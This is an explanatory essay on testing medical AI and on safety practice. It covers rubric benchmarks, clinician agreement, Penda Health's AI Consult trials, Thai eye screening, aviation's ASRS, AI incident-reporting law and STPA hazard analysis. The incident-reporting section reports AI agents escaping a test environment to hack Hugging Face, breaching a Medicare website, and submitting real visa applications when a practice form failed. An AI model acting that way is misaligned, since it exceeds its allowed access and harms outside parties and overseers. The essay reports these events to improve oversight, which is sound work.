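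The choice of test cases also helps explain the low starting scores. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance used cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A later model would probably do better on these cases even if its failures had only shifted to different ones.

The estimate from actual use avoids this problem but depends on finding rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 100 in a million messages (0.01 per cent) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other messages would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A small change in the detector could therefore noticeably change the measured failure rate.

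### When the experts who set the standard disagree

The clinicians who rated the replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. With two possible verdicts, they would have agreed about half the time by tossing a coin.

Suppose every reply has a right verdict, and each clinician reaches it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 74 per cent, *p* must be about 0.85. A single clinician would then mark a model with perfect judgement wrong in about 15 per cent of cases. Having several clinicians mark each reply would reduce the error.

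More markers would not help if the clinicians disagree about what good care is. One may want a chatbot to ask directly about suicide as soon as someone sounds hopeless, while another may worry that the question will end the conversation. A majority vote then decides which approach the model follows, and the result depends partly on which clinicians the company chose. OpenAI has not published the disputed replies, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disagreement was about what good care is.

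Random disagreement would usually hide a difference between two models rather than create one, so the clinicians' preference for the newer model is probably real, provided they did not know which model had written each reply. A difference of only a few percentage points would be much less reliable.

### Spring Health's test of chatbots and suicide risk

VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, shows how much of this disagreement better rules and training can remove. Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed it independently of OpenAI. One AI model plays a distressed user, the chatbot under test replies, and a third model judges the whole conversation.

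*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in the first trial, 15 clinicians matched one another's ratings only 36 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The AI judge gave the top rating, "best practice", in 88 per cent of cases, while the clinicians gave it in 46 per cent. The clinicians rated 7 per cent of the behaviour as actively damaging, a rating the judge never used.

Spring Health then refined the test and trained its raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians took part, and three rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. They used a form with 30 specific items, and the worst fault on each question decided its rating.

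Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any two of them gave the same rating about 83 per cent of the time, even though they had four ratings to choose from and OpenAI's clinicians had only two. The AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

In 27.5 per cent of the clinicians' disagreements, one rated as best practice what another rated as high potential for harm. Because the worst fault decides the rating, a single disputed item can move a conversation from the top rating to the bottom. The models used as judges missed between 15 and 23 per cent of the ratings of high potential for harm given by a majority of the clinicians, which is a serious weakness in a safety test.

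All six clinicians and everyone who wrote the study worked for Spring Health, and the clinicians had trained together on the form. Part of the improvement may reflect rating habits they shared, and clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. The clinicians also found the simulated users' communication only somewhat realistic, mainly because the users repeated themselves. The designers had set how openly each user would talk about suicide, but the clinicians' ratings matched that setting only 36.5 per cent of the time. This matters because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise.

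The test did identify a habit that clinicians learn and chatbots often lack, asking directly whether someone is suicidal or unsafe. In half the conversations, the AI judge marked the chatbot as potentially harmful because it failed to find this out about the user. A rule about asking is easy to write and check.

### What a finished text leaves out

The HealthBench grader marks only the last reply in a conversation someone else wrote, so it cannot reward a model for a question the model would have asked five messages earlier. VERA-MH covers whole conversations but stopped them at 20 turns. A psychiatrist who has seen a patient every month for two years notices that he has started arriving late and no longer mentions his sister. The patient's latest message shows neither change, and neither change alone would alarm a stranger.

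OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. In August 2025 it listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. Describing later work on recognising context, it wrote that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". It has since tried giving models safety summaries to help them recognise such risks. These summaries may recover warning signs that a user typed, but not those that only someone in the room could see.

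One of OpenAI's own example replies shows how hard it can be to judge a reply from its text alone. A user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give him, not to replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question to learn what the user finds difficult about other people, but when a chatbot asks it, the question may just keep him talking to the chatbot. Under a rubric, the reply could earn credit for encouraging human contact, but whether the question was good depends on what happens next.

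Training makes these omissions more important. A model that earns points for recommending professional help will learn to recommend it even to people who have just said they can't afford it, unless another criterion discourages that. Like many of MYCIN's rules, the criterion that rewards recommending help omits the reason for it, which would show when to make an exception.

Some evidence suggests that models have learned more than the criteria in the rubrics. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to typical health questions, again with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed information. This is a better test than an automated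 checklist because physicians can object to a fault that no criterion mentions. However, the panel still judged only finished texts, on qualities much like those in the rubrics.

### Criteria that others can check

The best argument for rubrics is that people can inspect them and disagree with them. If a doctor writes that an answer should lose 8 points for recommending aspirin, a colleague can argue that the penalty is too small. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called grading each reply against physicians' criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

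Others have argued with HealthBench in this way. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without giving reasons or linking them to medical evidence, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. This would make the weights easier to defend, but guidelines leave out much of the know-how that OpenAI consulted practitioners for. Borgohain and Mariathas could study the physicians' disagreements only because OpenAI released each physician's marks. Spring Health also published its code, conversations and ratings, and its first trial showed that its judge was too lenient, which it could then correct.

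Outside clinicians cannot dispute the scoring guide for OpenAI's mental health tests because they have not read it. Willison (2025) complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the names of categories.

Publishing the criteria does not guarantee a repeatable score either, because a person or model still has to interpret them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) tested several AI graders on picking the better of two written arguments. Their accuracy ranged from 65 to 90 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it gave yes-or-no verdicts or marks out of ten.

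### Whether scores predict safety in use

A high score matters to patients only if it goes with better results in practice, and the evidence that it does is still limited. Bentley and colleagues write that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations and to what happens to users afterwards. In its safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that its tests concentrate on conversations close to the worst case, while its measurements in actual use show how often problems occur and how users' behaviour changes.

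Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work and rated 99.6 per cent of the replies safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that were not. It scored 59 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. The two results are compatible, since the benchmark over-represents hard cases and deducts points for omissions that a working doctor might not notice or mind, but a hospital could not have estimated either figure from the other.

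OpenAI also reported in June 2026 that the share of health replies with a possible factual error had fallen by 71 per cent in two months of actual use. Automated monitors flagged these possible errors, so the replies improved by the monitors' standard, but the figure doesn't measure whether fewer people came to harm.

To learn whether scores predict safety, researchers would have to put models with different scores into similar clinics and count missed emergencies, wrong treatments and other harms. A study of one tool with real patients, such as AI Consult in Nairobi, can show whether that tool helps, but not whether a tool with a higher score would help more.

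## An AI error checker in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe a visit in which a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult flagged the drug as unnecessary, and the clinician removed it.

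Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers treat people of all ages for almost anything, often with no specialist to ask. Penda first tried to help them with written rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, these and other improvements had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. But as with MYCIN, the rules covered only the conditions somebody had written them for, whereas a language model could comment on any visit.

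### A tool that waited to be asked

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button, chose a topic such as the notes or the treatment plan, and read the model's feedback.

Penda's quality team then picked 100 cases at random and rated the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not rate the last case because the notes had too little detail. The team found no harmful advice, but 99 cases are too few to rule out harmful advice in up to 3 per cent of visits. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so a 3 per cent rate would mean at least 30 visits with harmful advice each day.

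Clinicians used this version in only about 60 per cent of visits, and in many cases they did not act on correct, practical advice. Asking for feedback interrupted the visit. Clinicians also had to have a doubt before they would ask, so they had little reason to ask about a problem they had overlooked.

### Moving the check earlier

The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit in the background. Whenever a clinician types in an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, and then clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but she still makes the decision.

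Penda had first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already told the patient what would happen next and found it uncomfortable to take that back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician leaves each field. The clinicians' knowledge of this awkwardness was relational tacit knowledge, since any of them could have explained it, but a software designer would have had little reason to ask.

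The colours also changed in testing. The first design had only red pop-ups, so it couldn't show less urgent advice without interrupting. It also showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The later design added the green tick so they knew they could move on.

Testers found a more irritating fault when a red alert about an earlier field appeared while they were typing in the next. The software treated their click to acknowledge the alert as a sign that they had finished typing. It checked the half-written notes, found them incomplete and opened another red alert. Penda's engineers broke the loop by no longer treating such clicks as the end of typing.

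Speed mattered more than Penda had expected. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda preferred a faster model that would give advice while the clinician could still use it. Benchmarks such as HealthBench do not time the answers, so they would favour the slower model. Even GPT-4o became slow once clinicians in all the clinics were using it at once. Penda discovered this only by sending staff to watch clinicians at work, and then rewrote the software so that answers took less than three seconds on average.

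### When to interrupt

During the rollout, AI Consult made about seven or eight checks per visit, so even a low rate of false alarms could have caused alert fatigue. If 5 per cent of checks produced a needless red alert, a clinician who saw 40 patients in a shift would have to dismiss about 15 alerts. Staff at Duke University's hospital had learned to dismiss pop-up warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Duke's researchers responded by sending more selective alerts to a team of rapid response nurses, who then informed the doctors.

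Penda controlled its alerts mainly through the written instructions it gave the model, which included examples of what deserved each colour. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that it was reasonable to ask for these details, but recording them all would have required clinicians to keep records very differently. Penda therefore raised the threshold for a red alert. Under the current instructions, for example, a missing sexual history does not warrant a red alert if the patient has a mild sore throat, but a missing abdominal examination does if the patient may have appendicitis.

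Other instructions record facts about the clinics that a model could not have inferred. Clinicians usually write their first notes before the laboratory has done its tests, so the model should not flag missing results. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that early in the rollout AI Consult raised alerts when children's blood pressure was missing, although Penda does not routinely measure it. Penda learned of such mistakes through surveys, online discussions and visits to every clinic.

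The clinicians' comments at the end of the rollout show that the tool still lacked some local knowledge. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Others wanted the advice to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and to suggest drugs they could obtain. Some still mentioned alert fatigue, understandably, because at the start of the rollout at least one of the model's first checks came back red in 45 per cent of visits.

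### Coaching the clinicians

Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians on 30 January 2025. For comparison, it ran the tool silently for the others, recording the alerts they would have received. It then measured how often each group finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged most of them good.

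In March Penda began what it calls active deployment. It chose a successful user at each clinic as a peer champion. These champions and the branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits to their colleagues and coached them individually. At training sessions, senior clinicians went through real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Penda also told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. It publicly recognised those who used the tool well.

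Coaching also revealed that some clinicians were used to writing up their notes after the visit, so a patient might already be collecting the medicine when the warning about it appeared. Penda taught them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

The "left in red" rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40 per cent among those without it. The tool's apparent effect on most kinds of error also grew.

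| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction with AI Consult, after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues credit active deployment for much of the improvement. But Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and by March the clinicians had more practice with it. Chance could also explain the increases for diagnosis and treatment, by a standard calculation. The fall in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that clinicians had changed what they did. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were slipping back by the end, so coaching did not have a lasting effect on everyone.

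### Fewer errors in the notes

The study compared visits at 15 clinics, where 57 clinicians had AI Consult and 49 did not. It reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary lists 20,859 visits for one group where the paper lists 20,589, which would account for the difference.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period after coaching began, when clinicians with the tool made diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent of visits, compared with 35 per cent for those without it, and treatment errors in about 49 per cent, compared with 57 per cent. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among those with AI Consult, and stayed at 45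 to 50 per cent among the others.

However, the physicians saw only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end those using it typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect better notes more than better care, especially for history-taking, where the reduction was largest. A fuller note could also prevent a red alert. Better notes help the next clinician, but they are worth less than correct treatment.

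The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Ratings by two of OpenAI's models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 19.1 per cent with o3 and 21.5 per cent with GPT-4.1. Korom and colleagues suggest that the reduction may have been larger because another OpenAI model had already been advising the clinicians on their notes.

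Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients did not answer. Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they were pleased to get a prescription.

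There was also a cost in time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each clinic, which is a strength of the study. But the clinicians knew which group they were in and worked alongside colleagues from the other one. One clinician noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI", which would make the tool look less useful than it was. Only the group with AI Consult received coaching and personal scores, however, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. The comparison group might also have improved if its notes had received the same attention.

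Ten of the 18 authors work for Penda and seven for OpenAI, which also paid for the study and helped analyse it. The blinded ratings and published code offer some protection against bias, but a trial led by other people would be more convincing.

### A trial of whether patients did better

Such a trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two Penda employees with stock options in the company were among the authors.

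The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as patients returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

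The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

Six Kenyan family physicians read the notes from 2,000 of the visits and more often judged the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. This supports the earlier finding but again depends on written notes. The groups did not differ significantly on several more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

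The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An earlier audit had found no harmful advice, but it was a tenth of the size and covered the first version. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent. The panel judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72 per cent of cases, so clinicians still failed to use much of the good advice.

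Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions. This may be one reason for the weaker result. Another may be that some clinicians in the comparison group had just spent eleven weeks with AI Consult, unless the new random assignment happened to match the old one. Any good habits they had learned would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

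Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. She recalled a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast pulse prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Cases like this are too rare to change an average over thousands of patients, even though they matter a great deal to the families involved.

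A green tick is less reliable than Njeri's experience might suggest. In the first study, the physicians found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where the final colour for treatment was green, compared with 68 per cent where it was red. The colours were informative, but a clinician who stopped checking after seeing green would often miss errors. This form of complacency is familiar from aviation.

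### Eye screening in Thailand

Google had similar problems several years earlier with a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist to read, which can take weeks. Google's system could in principle give an answer within ten minutes.

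The system had done well in the laboratory and on photographs of Thai patients. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2018) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. But the test used only photographs clear enough to grade, which excluded the kind that later caused the most trouble.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). At first, patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even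 if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each photograph, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in two hours.

The strict quality threshold had a sensible purpose, since a blurred picture can hide disease. Its designers weighed the risk of missing a disease against that of rejecting a picture. The nurses also knew that a rejection could mean a lost day's pay or a journey without a car for the patient. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google's team changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed each rejected picture with the patient's records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

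The fieldwork also showed a use for the system that accuracy tests would not have revealed. Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and the nurses hoped that the system's result would support them. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. Most could recognise disease but not judge its severity.

The system's readings were accurate despite these problems. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that, in a study of 7,651 Thai patients between 2018 and 2020, the system identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7 per cent accuracy in live use. The difficulties were in getting a usable picture to the system and in what happened to the patient when that failed.

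Clinics outside Thailand also take poor photographs. In an American comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, against 14.5 per cent from specialist clinics, where a trained photographer took them. Engineers can reduce the dependence on a good internet connection more easily than they can improve the photographs. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes sorting the photographs on a device in the clinic and uploading only those that may show disease, but this has been tested only on an existing collection of images.

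### What an offline test could have found

Some of these problems needed a working clinic to reveal them, but several did not.

| Problem | How people discovered it | Could a test without patients have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about children's missing blood pressure | Clinicians' feedback | Yes, by running the model on old records and asking Penda's clinicians to read the alerts |
| Repeated red pop-ups | Testing before launch | Yes, but only by testing the whole software |
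| Slow answers | Watching clinicians | Yes, by simulating many users at once |
| Awkwardness of taking back advice | Testing with clinicians | Unlikely, unless someone had asked clinicians |
| Clinicians leaving good alerts unresolved | Comparing them with colleagues who saw no alerts | No |
| Rejected eye photographs | Use in Thai clinics | Yes, by keeping the poor photographs in the test |
| Slow uploads | Use in Thai clinics | Partly, by measuring each clinic's connection |
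| Burden of needless referrals | Watching and interviewing nurses | No, though nurses could have predicted it |

Most of the tests marked "yes" are cheap to run, but their designers would first have to know what to include. A researcher who removes blurred photographs to measure accuracy cleanly is following good laboratory practice, but may not know how many blurred photographs a busy nurse takes. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights in Thailand. That may be too confident, since Google's researchers did fieldwork before installing the system and still ran into these problems.

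Penda's silent mode falls between a laboratory test and a full launch. The software processes real visits as they happen, on the clinic's own computers and connection, while staff work as usual. If Google had first run its system this way in Thailand, it could have counted the rejected photographs and slow uploads within days, without sending any patients on unnecessary journeys.

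## Incident reports, hazard analysis and checklists from aviation

Penda found many of AI Consult's faults because clinicians reported them to its staff. American aviation has gathered this kind of knowledge nationally since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system with support from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can report something that went wrong or nearly did.

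### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance as they approached Washington's Dulles airport. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had reported a similar incident to their company two months before, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), told the pilots' association AOPA that the FAA had heard from the airline and "didn't know what to do with the information".

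The FAA started its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. It was asking pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. The pilots' union said the reports could not go to the FAA and proposed sending them to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Suppose a misleading chart causes one crew in 100 to descend too early, and one in 200 of those crews hits the ground. In 20,000 flights there will be about 200 early descents and one crash. Even if only 5 per cent of the crews that descend early report it to NASA, there will be about ten reports for every crash. Crews that had a near miss can also explain what they thought the chart meant.

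### What reporters get and who reads the reports

People who file reports get two kinds of protection. Under the regulation quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a mistake in another way, for example from radar, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. This second protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

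According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts who read the reports are pilots, controllers and mechanics with more than 600 years of combined experience in aviation. Two of them screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. If something is unclear, an analyst may call the reporter. NASA then removes the names, sends the reporter the identifying part of the form as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

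The telephone call can recover relational tacit knowledge, as the laser builders' calls did. A pilot may write that she misread a sign but not mention that the cockpit lights were reflecting in the window, because that seems ordinary to her. A caller who has flown at night knows to ask about reflections.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it alerts people who can. It once warned Los Angeles airport about confusing markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would still enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

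NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023. Between 2014 and 2023 it issued about one alert for every 600 reports, so most of the work is reading reports that lead to no immediate warning. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. It has risen from about 400 a month in the first years to more than 8,800, but it partly depends on how willing people are to write. NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a way to detect weak signals and suggest hypotheses, and says it is not a "big data" system.

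### Reporting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, was modeled partly on aviation's records. Anyone can submit an incident, usually by linking to a news story, and editors decide whether to add it. This works for harms that reach the press, but a near miss in a clinic seldom becomes news, and an editor working from an article usually cannot question witnesses.

Several governments now require AI developers to report some incidents, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the main rules. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit from the beginning of 2027, using essentially the same definition. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models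 to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office without undue delay.

These definitions leave out many of the events developers could learn most from. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI did notify the EU, but Fischer and Presta doubt that the law required it to, because the hack caused none of the harms the law lists, such as death, injury or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

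| System | Who reports | What the reporter gets | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Confidentiality and, usually, no fine or suspension | Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, usually from published news | A public record | The database's editors |
| California's law | Mainly the developer | Compliance with the law | State officials |
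| EU AI Act | The developer | Compliance with the law | The EU's AI Office |

The Californian and European rules are closer to aviation's mandatory accident reporting than to ASRS. Aviation has both, so an event too small for the accident investigators can still be reported to NASA. Companies also report differently from individuals. A pilot who wants the waiver has ten days to file a report and writes down what she knows. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was complete.

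Neither Fischer and Presta nor GovAI mentions anyone reading the incident reports in California or Brussels who has experience running AI agents, or any practice of calling the engineers who saw the event. Regulators may still ask questions. The AI Office, for example, opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient, but an investigation is a poor way to get people to volunteer embarrassing details.

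GovAI recommends that governments extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they specify which data developers must keep, require independent investigations of the most serious cases, and try out "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. Safe harbor is the closest of these to the FAA's waiver. It would probably matter more for AI than removing names, because there are so few leading developers that an account of an escaped agent might identify the company anyway.

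The American federal government is still working out how AI developers should report incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The incident would have made a good ASRS report because it did little damage and showed that a model may look for the real system when the practice one breaks. Whether engineers volunteer such reports will depend partly on what the new process offers them in return.

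### Looking for hazards before an accident

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for dangers beforehand. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as designed. Engineers have used it in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and the car industry.

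The method has four steps. Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to mark urgent messages from patients, and a nurse calls those patients first.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying because help came too late. They then name the hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss. One hazard here is that an urgent message waits for hours, so the analysts set a requirement that no urgent message may wait that long.

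Next they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The manager decides what counts as urgent, the model marks messages as urgent, and the nurse calls patients. The nurse can correct a mark, and the manager sees a monthly count of marked messages. The diagram already shows a gap, because the manager doesn't find out about urgent messages the model failed to mark.

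In the third step the analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. They always consider the same four possibilities.

| Possibility | Unsafe version of "mark this message as urgent" |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The model leaves a message about chest pain unmarked |
| The action happens and causes a hazard | The model marks so many minor messages that the nurse stops hurrying |
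| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The mark appears after the nurse has gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The mark disappears before anyone has called the patient |

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. For the last row, the software might remove the mark as soon as the nurse opens the message. If she opens it in the corridor, planning to call after seeing another patient, nothing on the screen will remind her an hour later. The software has followed its specification, and the model has classified the message correctly, so a test of the model's accuracy would record a success.

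The four possibilities help the analysts decide where to look, but somebody still has to know that nurses open messages between patients. The method therefore works best when a nurse takes part in the analysis or an analyst has watched one work.

### First reactions and a trial on paper

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). They asked what these people thought of STPA and of failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each part can fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. None of the 30 had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for the older method and a new surgical technique for STPA, then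 discussed it with them for another ten.

Most welcomed the structure, because their existing methods were improvised and varied between teams. They liked that STPA starts from the people who could be harmed and covers what surrounds the model. But they doubted their companies would use it, and a product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Their companies rewarded product teams for launching, and people who found a risk often had no power to make anyone fix it.

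Some difficulties came from AI itself. One researcher said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA's second step requires. Others asked how anyone could analyse a general-purpose model before knowing where people would use it. An analyst can draw the control structure of a particular clinic, but a company releasing a chatbot to the public would need many such drawings.

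These are first impressions after 15 minutes, so they are better evidence about the companies than about the methods. Rismani and two colleagues later published case studies applying STPA to narrow-purpose AI systems.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines whether STPA could help with the most advanced models. Mylius started from a published sketch of how a company might safely use an AI agent for its own research without fully trusting the agent. He listed six kinds of loss and drew on a list of 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard through to a few detailed scenarios.

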